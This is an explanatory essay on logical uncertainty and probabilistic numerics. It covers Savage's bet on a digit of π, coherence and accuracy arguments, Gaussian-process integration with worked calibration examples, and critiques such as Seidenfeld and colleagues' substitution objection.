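# What probabilistic numerics implies for bounded reasoners and logical uncertainty

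## Uncertainty about the result of a fixed computation

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that already follows from what a person knows, such as the output of a program whose code they can read. The best-known example, from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), is a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory of personal probability treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief and requires the person to act on every logical implication of what they know. Savage observed that the bettor would have to compute the digit first to comply fully, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking opened a reply with Savage's passage and thought the problem was entirely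 general.

Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the digit is a 7, and computing the digit costs $20 in computer time. A sensible person values the ticket at about a dollar and doesn't compute the digit. Under a strict reading of the theory, the ticket is worth either $10 or nothing, and anyone who offers a dollar for it has made a mistake.

Meanwhile, a branch of applied mathematics called probabilistic numerics has developed that routinely assigns probabilities to fixed results. Its methods return a probability distribution for the result of an unfinished calculation, where older numerical methods return a single number. People disagree about what its success shows about Savage's puzzle, and the disagreement depends on a few ideas from the theory of rational belief.

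### Why the digit gets probability 0 or 1

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone with credence 0.8 in rain tomorrow is 80 percent confident that it will rain. Bayesian epistemology, the standard theory of credences, holds that they should obey the laws of probability. The law that causes the problem here is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). It holds because B is true either with A or without A, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative. The law is uncontroversial when A is "the card is a heart" and B is "the card is red".

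Credence in a claim must be at least as high as credence in anything that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a finite computation proves it, so it holds in every logically possible case, including every case where 1+1=2. This means 1+1=2 implies the claim, and since 1+1=2 has credence 1, the claim must also have credence 1. If the claim is false, the same argument gives its negation credence 1 and the claim itself credence 0. Either way, the law rules out 0.1, the answer almost everybody would give. Every provable truth of arithmetic must likewise have credence 1, since each follows from 1+1=2 (or from any other statement).

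Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the underlying assumption that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, argues against it with a simple example. A first-year student who has just learned truth tables has to check the formula ((p → q) → p) → p using a four-row table. The student starts out unsure and grows more confident as each row comes out true, which is surely not irrational. Yet the laws of probability require the student to have credence 1 in the formula before beginning the table.

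Probability theory allows for uncertainty about empirical facts, but not for uncertainty that thinking alone could resolve. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer that runs a known algorithm. An observer may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, or because the observer has not had time to work out what the algorithm does. More thinking would resolve the second uncertainty but not the first.

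A theory that allows credence 0.5 that some distant digit of π is odd must excuse the reasoner from recognizing certain implications, as well as from knowing certain truths. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki page on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes the problem that otherwise arises. One of the two parities is wrong, and in classical logic a falsehood implies anything, including that someone betting on the digit will win $1 billion. A bettor with credence 0.5 in the wrong parity should therefore value the bet at $500 million. But if the digit is even, deriving the billion dollars from "the digit is odd" requires a proof that it is even, which is the computation the bettor has skipped. Hacking, and later Daniel Garber, roughly excused reasoners from such implications by tying the rules to what a person has worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues respond that this leaves open what the credences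 should be before the proof is found.

### The case for the rules

The laws of probability have serious arguments behind them, which is why one cannot simply drop them when they become inconvenient.

One argument concerns coherence. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which ensures that no set of bets guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. This agent will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent spends $105, collects $100 and loses $5 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and the Dutch book argument concludes that credences that allow such a set of bets are irrational.

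Suppose a bettor has credence 0.1 that the digit is a 7 and 0.9 that it is not, so the two sum to 1. If the digit is in fact a 4, a $10 ticket that pays $100 on a 7 loses in every logically possible case, so buying it is already a sure loss. Oddly, the bookmaker has to compute the digit to find this Dutch book. Losing to someone who has done a long calculation does not seem to be a failure of reason in the way that holding credences of 0.75 and 0.30 together is.

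A second argument uses accuracy instead of money. It relies on a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty for forecasts that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. The usual example is the squared-error score, which gives a forecast p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. Over a set of digit claims of which one in ten is true, the average penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1, 0.10 for a forecast of 0, and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. So 0.1 is the best forecast for someone who must treat all the claims alike. Pettigrew explains how the accuracy argument nevertheless leads back to requiring omniscience. On the standard argument, a credence is irrational if some alternative is guaranteed to be more accurate. For a single false claim, the penalty is 0.01 for credence 0.1 and zero for credence 0 in every logically possible world. Whether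 the bettor deserves blame for 0.1 then depends on whether "guaranteed" means guaranteed by logic or as far as the bettor can tell.

Calibration is a less demanding standard. A forecaster is calibrated when their credences match frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the claims they give credence 0.7 are true. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner is unreliable because the things it rates at 30 percent happen 80 percent of the time. Calibration does not require omniscience. Someone who gives 0.1 to each of a thousand claims of the form "this digit is a 7", and finds about a hundred of them true, is well calibrated even though each of those credences violates the laws of probability. But calibration can only be assessed over a set of claims, and Savage's bettor has only one.

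The other rules concern learning. A person's prior is the set of credences they hold before getting some evidence, and their posterior is the set they hold afterwards. The rule of conditionalization sets the posterior credence in A equal to the prior credence in A given the evidence. For example, if the bettor starts with a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits and then hears from a reliable source that the digit is odd, their credence in each even digit drops to 0 and their credence in each odd digit rises to 0.2.

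Even this small example raises two difficulties. First, coherence does not determine the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes subjective Bayesians, who permit any coherent prior, from objective Bayesians, who also require freedom from bias, roughly equal credence in each possibility unless there is a reason to favor one. The prior of 0.1 for each digit rests on something like that extra requirement. Second, conditionalization assumes that the reasoner can tell which possibilities the evidence excludes. This is easy when the evidence is "the digit is odd". But if the evidence is a theorem about π whose bearing on the digit takes a week to work out, the reasoner can know the theorem without knowing which possibilities it excludes.

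### From tables of logarithms to numerical methods

Long before Savage, the mathematician Henri Poincaré readily used such probabilities. The *Introduction* to Cambridge University Press's textbook on probabilistic numerics quotes his *Calcul des Probabilités* of 1896. Poincaré wrote that the sixth decimal of a number in a table of logarithms has an a priori probability of 1/10 of being a 6, although the data fully determine the digit and anyone who took the trouble could find it out. He then treated the unknown error in the same way for interpolation, which estimates a function between the points where someone has evaluated it, and for the approximate integration methods of Cotes and Gauss.

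Poincaré later called this the first degree of ignorance in *Science and Hypothesis*. A person in this state has all the data and lacks only the calculation, while in the second degree one knows the law that governs a system but not its initial state. He also offered a check, which assigns each of the first 10,000 logarithms in a table +1 if its third decimal is even and −1 if it is odd. The average is close to zero. Poincaré reported a proof that it is smaller than 0.003, and the only facts about the logarithm that the proof used were bounds on its first and second derivatives. These bounds therefore explain why a credence of 1/2 in "even" is calibrated over the table.

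Poincaré's example is easy to accept because he picks the logarithm at random, so the probability can be read as an ordinary frequency over the entries of a table. Savage's bettor faces one specific digit that nobody picked at random.

Interpolation is harder to explain away like that, because there is no table of functions to count over. As Oates and Sullivan recount in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (2019), Poincaré wrote the unknown function as a power series, A₀ + A₁x + A₂x² and so on, and gave each coefficient an independent normal distribution. He then asked for the function's probable value at a new point, given its values at n others. The normal distributions, which somebody has to choose, serve as a prior in the modern sense.

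Some people who compute with such probabilities do not regard them as rational credences. Oates and Sullivan quote John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine, who wrote in 1947 that round-off errors are uniquely defined functions of the inputs, but that "we best treat them as random variables" because we are ignorant of their true nature. Oates and Sullivan read this as a utilitarian view, in which the random model is a shortcut that is easier to handle than the truth.

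A typical method in modern probabilistic numerics begins with a prior over the unknown object (often a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions), updates it on the finitely many values it has computed, and returns a posterior for the integral or the solution. In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) ask whether it makes sense to assign a probability distribution to the solution x of the equations Ax = b when A and b are both known. They think it does, because probability can express missing information whether or not anything is random.

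A theory of logical uncertainty has a wider scope. It should specify what credences a bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory, ought to have in any mathematical claim, and how further thought should change them. For instance, the reasoner's credences in two claims it knows to be incompatible, such as "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1", should sum to at most 1 even before anyone runs the program. Its credence in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" should be about 0.1 when *n* is large and there is no shortcut for finding the digit.

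These demands have proved hard to meet. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant and colleagues worked, announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein whose abstract states that no satisfactory theory yet existed. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported one way to get coherence of this kind and another to get the statistical guess about π, but difficulty in getting both at once. Mathematicians already make such statistical guesses without a theory. The blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) cites the Cohen-Lenstra heuristics, which assign probabilities to statements about class numbers (whole numbers that measure how far unique factorization fails in a number system), and raises the question of what would make any such assignment reasonable.

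### What the success of numerical methods might show

Someone who cites probabilistic numerics in this debate may be making any of four claims, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that its success shows that useful credences about a fixed computation are possible. A single well-calibrated method would be enough to establish this and to answer the objection that such credences make no sense.

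The claim that the ordinary Bayesian rules suffice for such credences is much stronger. It holds only if the method reaches its answers by conditionalizing a prior, and only if specifying what information the method has about the formula does not reintroduce the demand for omniscience. The claim that a general theory of logical uncertainty is unnecessary is stronger still. It does not follow from the sufficiency of the Bayesian rules in numerical work, since those rules might work for integrals but not for digits of π or unproved conjectures.

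Or the success might show nothing about logic. Perhaps a numerical method samples the function as an unknown object, much as a geologist samples a hillside, so its uncertainty is ordinary empirical uncertainty. Its error bars could then be excellent without bringing us any closer to solving Savage's puzzle.

There are five views on these possibilities. Hennig and colleagues hold that computed values are data, like the results of an experiment, so ordinary Bayesian inference applies to them. Critics object that such a method replaces the original question with an easier one, because it ignores most of what the known formula already determines. Garrabrant and colleagues want credences for every sentence of a formal language, and propose logical inductors, which are computable sequences of credences that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. A fourth view attaches credences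 to methods and judges each method by its record over a whole class of questions, so there is no correct credence for a single digit of π considered alone. The fifth view goes back to Savage's complaint about the effort computation takes, and holds that credences about computations matter because they help a reasoner choose what to compute next. The textbook's *Introduction* similarly argues that a solver that estimates its own uncertainty can weigh the benefit of another iteration against the computation it requires, and stop early when a rough answer is enough.

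## The view that a numerical method gathers evidence like any experiment

Using probability to describe an unknown physical quantity is rarely controversial. The electron has one fixed mass, yet physicists report it with an error bar. The error bar expresses what they still don't know after finitely many measurements, not variation in the mass. Hennig and colleagues, who take probability to express missing information, treat the solution of a numerical problem the same way. On their view, a probability distribution can describe uncertainty about the solution of Ax = b even though there is exactly one solution.

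On this view, a computer can lack information about the solution even when it holds A and b in memory. This is clearest for integrals. Hennig and colleagues take the function f(x) = exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), which a computer evaluates in nanoseconds, and ask for its integral from −3 to 3, which has no simple formula. The integral depends on the function's value at infinitely many points. If one has computed f at only twenty of them, a great many curves with different integrals still pass through all twenty values. The view treats these values as data from which one infers the integral. Critics reply that the formula for f excludes every curve but one. For a linear system, information is missing more because of the amount of computation required. Standard exact methods need on the order of 10¹⁸ operations for a million equations in a million unknowns, so practical solvers stop early.

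The idea is older than the name "probabilistic numerics". According to Oates and Sullivan, Al'bert Sul'din in Kazan showed around 1960 that a classical integration rule has the smallest average squared error if the integrand is modelled as Brownian motion. Sul'din treated this as a fact about the rule's performance over an imagined population of integrands. Mike Larkin, who worked for the UK Atomic Energy Authority in the 1960s, went further and made the output of the calculation a probability distribution over the integral. The arithmetic is the same, but Larkin's distribution is a credence about the particular integral being computed. Persi Diaconis returned to Sul'din's result in 1988 and asked which other classical methods have a Bayesian reading. Anthony O'Hagan's work on integration followed in 1991, and Oates and Sullivan regard it as partly a rediscovery of Larkin. The view is still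 current. ICML's *Probabilistic Numerics*, the abstract of a 2026 session at a large machine learning conference, discusses the error that comes from insufficient data alongside the insufficient resources available for computation.

### The recipe

In the general recipe that Hennig and colleagues give, a numerical method starts with a prior and updates it to a posterior, treating each computed value as a noiseless observation. A rule picks the next computation, and the method repeats these steps until the error bar is small enough or time runs out.

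The equations 2x + y = 3 and x + 2y = 3, whose solution is x = 1, y = 1, illustrate the steps. Suppose that under the prior x and y are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the method has used only the first equation. That equation rules out every point off the line 2x + y = 3. The posterior is a normal distribution along the line, centered on the line's closest point to the origin, (1.2, 0.6), with standard deviation 1. The true solution is about 0.45 from the center, within one standard deviation. Using the second equation as well leaves only the point (1, 1), with no uncertainty.

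This reasoning obeys the laws of probability. The alternatives are points in the plane, and the reasoner updates by ordinary conditionalization on the first equation, which excludes most of them. The intermediate credence exists only because the reasoner temporarily ignores the second equation, although it was given from the start.

The solver works through combinations of equations in the same way when there are thousands of unknowns. Hennig and colleagues describe a version with a prior over the inverse of A that reproduces the conjugate gradient method, a standard solver for large systems since 1952. Similar results hold for Runge-Kutta methods, which solve differential equations, and for BFGS, a widely used optimization method. In each case the center of the posterior is exactly the classical method's answer.

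A large part of the case for this view is that engineers have trusted these methods for decades, and a Bayesian with a suitable prior would have given the same answers. But the match covers only the answers, because many priors give the same posterior mean with different error bars. For conjugate gradients, the priors that fit have more free parameters than a typical run has observations, so the run cannot by itself determine how wide the error bar should be. Hennig and colleagues call choosing among these priors "uncertainty calibration" and treat it as a separate task.

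### Gaussian processes and the trapezoid rule

For an integral, the unknown object is a function, so the recipe needs a prior over functions. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, under which the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. It is defined by a mean function, often zero everywhere, and a covariance function k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together.

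Suppose a computer has evaluated the function at points X and obtained the values y. Write K for the matrix of covariances among those points. With a zero prior mean, the posterior is another Gaussian process, with

- mean k(x, X) K⁻¹ y
- covariance k(x, x′) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x′).

The values y appear only in the first formula. The error bars therefore depend on the prior and on where the computer evaluated the function, but not on the values themselves, unless someone uses them to adjust the prior.

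The simplest useful example is the Wiener prior, with k(x, x′) = min(x, x′). It describes Brownian motion, a jagged path that starts at 0. The path's change over any interval is normally distributed, independent of its earlier changes, with variance equal to the interval's length. Between two known points, the path is as likely to lie above the straight line joining them as below it, so the posterior mean joins the known points with straight segments. The region under each segment is a trapezoid, and adding up the areas gives the trapezoid rule. The linear-spline prior that Hennig and colleagues use for their example gives the same rule.

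The prior also supplies an error bar. In a gap of width h between neighboring points, the variance of the unknown value at distance t from the left end is t(h − t)/h, which is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. The area under the path across the gap has variance h³/12. The gaps are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the whole integral is one twelfth of the sum of the cubed gap widths. Larkin's output for the integral is the normal distribution with this variance, centered on the trapezoid estimate.

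### Integrating x²

The integral of f(x) = x² from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so we can easily check the error bar against the true value. With the interval divided into n equal parts, each gap has width 1/n, the posterior variance is n × (1/n)³/12 = 1/(12n²), and the standard deviation is 1/(n√12). The trapezoid rule overestimates this integral by exactly 1/(6n²).

At n = 10 the estimate is 0.335, which is off by 0.00167, or half a percent. The standard deviation is 0.0289, about 17 times as large. The 95 percent interval, from 0.278 to 0.392, contains the true value, but if the posterior were right, an error this small would occur only about one time in twenty. More computation makes the mismatch worse, because the standard deviation shrinks like 1/n and the error like 1/n². At n = 100 the standard deviation is 173 times the error.

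The obvious remedy is to fit the prior's scale to the function. Multiplying the covariance by a constant σ² doesn't change the trapezoid estimate, but it multiplies the standard deviation by σ. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) studied two ways of choosing σ² from the computed values. The more popular is maximum likelihood, which picks the σ² that makes those values most probable. For the Wiener prior, this means squaring the change in f across each gap, dividing by the gap's width, and averaging the results.

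For x², the average is (4/3 − 1/(3n²))/n. At n = 10 that is 0.133, so σ is 0.365 and the standard deviation falls from 0.0289 to about 0.0105. This is still about six times the error, and the ratio grows as 2√n. The ratio grows because x² changes in proportion to h over a short gap h, while a Brownian path typically changes by about √h. A single scale factor can't correct for that difference at every n.

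The other way is cross-validation, which leaves out each computed value in turn, predicts it from the rest, and sets σ² by how accurate the predictions are. Naslidnyk and colleagues proved that for functions smoother than Brownian paths, the resulting error bars for individual function values shrink at the same rate as the errors over a wider range of smoothness than under maximum likelihood. Interior cross-validation, a variant that ignores the two endpoints, widens that range further. Applying their formulas to the integral of x² gives the following ratios of standard deviation to true error, where a ratio far above 1 means too little confidence and a ratio far below 1 means too much.

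| Scale of the Wiener prior | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 17.3 | 173 |
| Maximum likelihood | 6.3 | 20 |
| Cross-validation | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Interior cross-validation | 0.7 | 0.24 |

The last row is surprising because interior cross-validation is the best of the four for individual values of the function. The straight segments lie above the curve of x² in every gap, so the errors all have the same sign and add up. Under the Wiener prior, errors in different gaps are independent and would mostly cancel. The error bars can therefore be good for the function's values but badly overconfident for its integral.

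All four rows have the same good estimate, but the credence around it varies by a factor of more than 700 at n = 100. Anyone who cites the accuracy of numerical methods as evidence that the attached credences are rational has to distinguish the estimate from the credence.

Hennig and colleagues give an example in which the trapezoid rule's error bars shrink more slowly than its error. A prior that favors very smooth functions gives both a better estimate and an error bar closer to the actual error. They then repeat the experiment with a function drawn at random from the linear-spline prior. This time the trapezoid rule's error bars are right, and those from the smooth prior are much too narrow. They suggest that software could read the integrand's code, check how many times it is differentiable, and choose the prior to match.

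They also point out that some uses of the method do not need a well-scaled error bar. In one test they computed a 19-dimensional integral from the search for planets around other stars. A Bayesian method that assumed a smooth, positive integrand and chose its own evaluation points became accurate much faster than random sampling. This result supports using the prior to get good estimates, but it leaves open whether anyone should bet according to the posterior.

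### Calibration in practice

The x² example covers only one function, but calibration is judged over many cases. The most careful recent work on calibration is about probabilistic linear solvers, which apply the recipe to systems like Ax = b.

These solvers have found a use in machine learning. Fitting a Gaussian process to d data points requires solving a system of d equations, which takes time that grows like d³. A computation-aware Gaussian process solves the system only approximately and widens its error bars to account for the error this introduces. *Affine Tracing* (2026) describes this as an emerging application of probabilistic solvers. If it works, the final error bar covers both the uncertainty that more data would remove and the uncertainty that more computing would remove.

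Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024), in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, tested whether solvers' posteriors are calibrated. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the true function was a random draw from the prior, stopped each solver after five iterations, and recorded where the truth fell within the posterior. If a method is calibrated, these positions are spread evenly, so the truth falls in the lowest tenth of the posterior a tenth of the time. The most common solver, a Bayesian form of conjugate gradients, failed the test (p = 0.0084). The truth fell near the middle too often, which means the solver's error bars were too wide.

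Hegde and colleagues trace the failure to a mistake in the Bayesian reasoning. Conjugate gradients is fast because its choice of each new combination of equations depends on the unknown solution, but the usual update treats those combinations as fixed in advance. An experimenter would make the same mistake by letting the answer influence the choice of measurements and then ignoring this in the analysis.

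Two other solvers passed. One conditionalizes on randomly chosen combinations of equations (p = 0.68). It is properly Bayesian but approaches the solution slowly. The other builds on the Gauss-Seidel method, a classical way of improving a guess step by step (p = 0.67). It applies the same improving step to the whole prior distribution instead of conditionalizing, and the distribution contracts around the solution as the error shrinks. Hegde and colleagues proved that a calibrated solver of this sort yields a calibrated Gaussian process when the function comes from the prior. The solver's estimates were also better than those of conjugate gradients over the first few iterations, though not later.

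This is awkward for the claim that ordinary Bayesian rules suffice, although a defender can fairly say that the failure came from applying the rules wrongly and that the random solver shows the result of applying them correctly. In practice, however, the choice was between a fast method with a faulty update, a slow method with a correct one, and a method that reaches calibrated credences in another way. Hegde and colleagues recommend the third for problems where only a few iterations are feasible.

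The proof covers functions drawn from the prior, but the functions in real problems may not be. Hegde and colleagues therefore also tested calibration on global temperature data for January 1, 2024, with 64,700 data points and 100 held-out locations. They found no significant miscalibration for the Gauss-Seidel version (p = 0.47). This is encouraging, but a test on 100 locations at a single moment could easily miss moderate miscalibration.

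Others have tried to repair the conjugate gradient solver instead. *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG* (2025) reports better calibration from a randomized extra stage of computation. It also reports that when computing time is short, using some of it for calibration can give better results in a larger analysis than using all of it for accuracy. However, when the procedure stops early, its posterior still gives zero probability to some directions in which the estimate is wrong. This is more serious than an error bar of the wrong width, because no later conditionalization can raise a credence of zero in the truth.

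The evidence for differential equations is more favorable, though less detailed. ProbNum's *Accepted Papers*, from the field's first conference in 2025, includes work by Dingling Yao, Filip Tronarp and Nathanael Bosch on systems with uncertain parameters. Their uncertainty estimates closely matched reference solutions in several systems. Including the solver's own error helped prevent overconfidence, especially when the solver took large steps.

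Many scientific programs are too complicated to follow the recipe exactly. *Black Box Probabilistic Numerics* (2021) explains that the data a numerical method produces may be nonlinearly related to the unknown, which makes correct conditioning difficult. It proposes using only a program's final outputs, running the program at several levels of precision and extrapolating to the answer that infinite precision would give. Chen, Oates and Rau (2026), in *Calibrating Black-Box Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, point out that the number of runs is often small, which makes calibration hard. If a program has several outputs, treating each one separately can produce very different error bars for quantities that should be similarly accurate. They propose linking the predictions for related outputs.

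Together, these results answer the objection that credences about fixed computations make no sense. Some of these credences are calibrated over known classes of problems, and anyone can test that calibration. But treating computed values as data was not enough to achieve it, and each case took additional work.

### Whether logical uncertainty differs in kind

Hennig and colleagues limit their argument to numerical problems, but some writers on online rationality forums go further and see no difference in kind between uncertainty about a digit of π and uncertainty about a coin. Suppose someone tosses a coin into an opaque box. A person with credence 0.5 in both "heads" and "tails" gives positive credence to a falsehood, since one of the two is false. Someone who is unsure whether a remote digit of π is odd does the same. Critics usually reply that enough computing power would reveal the digit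 but not the coin. These writers answer that a device for seeing through the box would reveal the coin but not the digit, so both uncertainties are relative to the means a person has. They think it is a double standard to demand a description of worlds with a different π but not of worlds in which the coin landed the other way.

Their opponents say the difference lies in updating. Someone who learns that the coin landed heads discards the worlds where it landed tails and looks at what is true in the rest. But no consistent world has a different digit of π, so it is unclear what remains after discarding the others. The outcomes "odd" and "even", with probability 1/2 each, form a valid probability space for the digit alone, but they don't determine how the digit should bear on other mathematical claims. Timing is also different, because people can usually decide when to make their next empirical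 observation and think freely in the meantime. With logical uncertainty, the thinking itself produces observations, including ones that nobody set out to make.

Primality testing shows that updating on a computation can work well even for a yes-or-no question. About one in 2,300 numbers with a thousand digits is prime. A standard randomized test always passes a prime, and passes a composite number with probability at most 1/4. If a randomly chosen thousand-digit number passes ten independent tests, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is prime by at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, raising them from about 1 to 2,300 to roughly 455 to 1, even though arithmetic already determines whether it is prime. But the prior odds and the test's error rate both come from ordinary chance, because the number and the test's trial numbers are chosen at random. Nobody knows of a comparable test for the parity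 of a remote digit of π.

For numerical methods, the opponents' question has an answer that does not depend on chance in this way. The alternatives are curves or points in a plane, each a consistent object, and the prior specifies how a value in one place bears on values elsewhere. Where someone can supply a space like that, the forum writers seem to be right that updating on a computation works just like updating on a coin toss, but they do not supply one for a digit of π and an unrelated theorem.

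## The objection that numerical methods replace the question with an easier one

The alternative points and curves in a numerical method are open possibilities only for someone who has set aside part of the problem, such as the second equation in the earlier example. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate a general objection of this kind that they first published in 2012. They think a numerical method gets its coherent credences by replacing the original quantity with another that has the same value, but under a name that conceals this.

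### Why a constant leaves no room for doubt

The objection starts from a betting game that Bruno de Finetti devised. A bookie names a price p for a quantity X, and a gambler then chooses how many units, α, to trade. The bookie receives α(X − p), so the bookie buys if α is positive and sells if it is negative. De Finetti proved that the gambler has no guaranteed profit exactly when all the bookie's prices are expected values under one probability distribution over the possible states.

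Now let X be the sixth decimal of π, which is 2 in every state, so its expected value is 2 under every distribution. A bookie who gives each of the ten digits credence 0.1 prices X at 4.5. The gambler makes the bookie buy one unit at that price, and the bookie loses 2.5 in every state.

In the argument from 1+1=2, the bettor failed to notice an implication between two claims, which seemed excusable. Here a single price is enough to guarantee a loss. We could excuse this bettor only by changing which states count as possible.

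Ignorance about π can also leave someone unsure of the probability of a physical event. Suppose a point is picked at random inside a circle of radius r that contains a square whose corners lie on the circle. The square has area 2r² and the circle πr², so the probability that the point falls in the square is 2/π. A person who knows π only as far as 3.14159 can work out that this probability begins 0.6366 and that the next digit is 1 or 2. If offered a bet on the square at a price of 0.63662, they cannot tell whether it is favorable, though it is in fact very slightly unfavorable. They have a rule that fixes their credence about a physical event, but they don't know exactly what that credence is.

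### The Statistician's Stooge

The statistician I. J. Good imagined an assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, who sees all the data but reports only the summary the Statistician asked for. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the Stooge to turn the circle and square into a numerical method for finding the sixth decimal of π.

The Stooge takes a circle of radius √2 centered at the origin, so the corners of the square are at (±1, ±1). For each random point, the Stooge checks whether both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and reports 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The Statistician hears only that a 1 means the point fell in some region that a ruler and compass can construct. She uses θ for the unknown chance of a 1, starts with a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1, and conditionalizes on the reports.

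In the example, the Stooge draws 10¹⁶ points, and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them fall in the square. The Statistician's posterior then puts a probability above 0.999 on θ being between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π, and that if 2/π is in this range, the sixth decimal of π is 2. So the Stooge reports that the Statistician's credence that the sixth decimal is 2 is at least 0.999.

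Every step of her reasoning about θ is coherent, but her method is very slow. Drawing the points would take about four months at a billion per second, while a formula that John Machin found in 1706 gives the digit in six terms. The objection isn't about speed, though, and other numerical methods are much faster.

The objection is that the scheme works only while the Statistician doesn't know that the region is the inscribed square. If she learns this, then θ is the constant 2/π, and no intermediate credence about it is coherent. The Stooge needs the same information to score each point and to translate the result back into a digit. The scheme therefore requires one person who knows the region and another who doesn't, but in a real calculation a single reasoner has to fill both roles.

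This violates total evidence, the principle that credences must rest on everything the reasoner knows. The Statistician knows that π begins 3.14159, so she should be certain that 2/π lies in a particular interval about two millionths wide. Her uniform prior gives that interval a probability of about two in a million.

She could choose a prior confined to the interval, but she also knows other facts about π, and some of them would determine the digit if she worked out their consequences. Seidenfeld and colleagues see no way for her to specify a substitute quantity that captures exactly the mathematical facts she has overlooked.

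Anyone who ran this method on a computer would probably hide a second identity, because the random points would come from a pseudo-random number generator, which is a deterministic program. The Statistician's ones and zeros would be mathematical constants, like θ. Hennig and colleagues use the generator's determinism to argue against random sampling in general, which they say adds uncertainty about the generator's outputs to a procedure meant to reduce uncertainty.

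### The same substitution in numerical integration

In the earlier example, the formula f(x) = exp(−sin²(3x) − x²) fixes f everywhere, so the integral from −3 to 3 is the same number in every state. To spread credence over many curves, the reasoner has to think of f as "the function this program computes" and forget which function that is. One part of the software acts as the Stooge by evaluating the formula, and it passes twenty pairs of numbers to another part that does the statistics.

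This leaves out several facts that take about a minute to work out from the formula. Since sin² is always between 0 and 1, f lies between exp(−x²)/e and exp(−x²), so we know without evaluating f that the integral is between 0.65 and 1.78. f also has the same value at x and −x, so half the evaluations on a symmetric grid repeat the other half. Finally, f is smooth, whereas the linear-spline prior behind the trapezoid rule gives smooth curves probability zero.

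The reasoner is supposed to be ignorant of all this but perfect at linear algebra. The posterior mean contains the term K⁻¹y, which is itself the result of a deterministic calculation, yet the theory takes it as known. Similarly, Hennig and colleagues state that the Bayesian version of conjugate gradients reaches the true solution of N equations in at most N steps, "assuming exact computations". A computation-aware Gaussian process puts an error bar on the linear algebra, but the arithmetic behind that error bar has to be exact.

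Ignoring the time spent on linear algebra is reasonable when each evaluation of the integrand f takes a day. It is harder to defend when each evaluation takes nanoseconds, because the matrix work for an elaborate prior can easily take longer than evaluating f at several more points.

Hennig and colleagues point out that the source code gives the machine the formula and so, at least in principle, "a formal, complete, description of its task." They count this as an advantage over ordinary statistics, where one can seldom check whether a prior suits the process under study. They suggest checking whether the function is smooth, and software could also check for positivity, symmetry and bounds. On this view, neglecting the formula is a fault of crude methods, and better ones will use more of it.

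That answers the charge of carelessness, but the method still withholds information, as I. J. Good's Stooge does. A prior that used everything the source code implies would contain a single curve, leaving nothing to estimate. The software has to stop extracting information at some point, and the laws of probability do not determine where.

A defender can respond that the black box accurately models what the computer has computed. A reasoner can have a formula in memory without knowing its values, and can't use f(0.37) to place a bet before working it out. This is convincing for a climate simulation with a hundred thousand lines of code, because hardly anyone could deduce a useful fact about the output without running it. It is less convincing for a one-line formula, because noticing that sin² never exceeds 1 is also a computation, and a reasoner who has done it should include the result.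 An accurate model would therefore need a complete account of what the reasoner has worked out, and Seidenfeld and colleagues say nobody knows how to write one down.

The objection weakens the claim that ordinary Bayesian rules are sufficient to justify the credence, because the method has to suspend one of those rules, the requirement of total evidence. The numbers are still just as useful, since someone who needs 2/π can use an accurate estimate of θ, whatever they call it.

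### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and ask how incoherent it is. They prefer this to Garber and Haim Gaifman's proposal to weaken the logic, because people's actual mistakes in reasoning need not follow any weaker set of rules.

Their measure comes from *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998), which divides the sure loss by the amount the bets tie up, called the escrow. The agent with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 in a claim and its negation paid $105 for its bets and was certain to lose $5, a rate of just under 5 percent. Rounding credences to two or ten decimal places may make them incoherent, but by this measure the incoherence is much smaller with ten.

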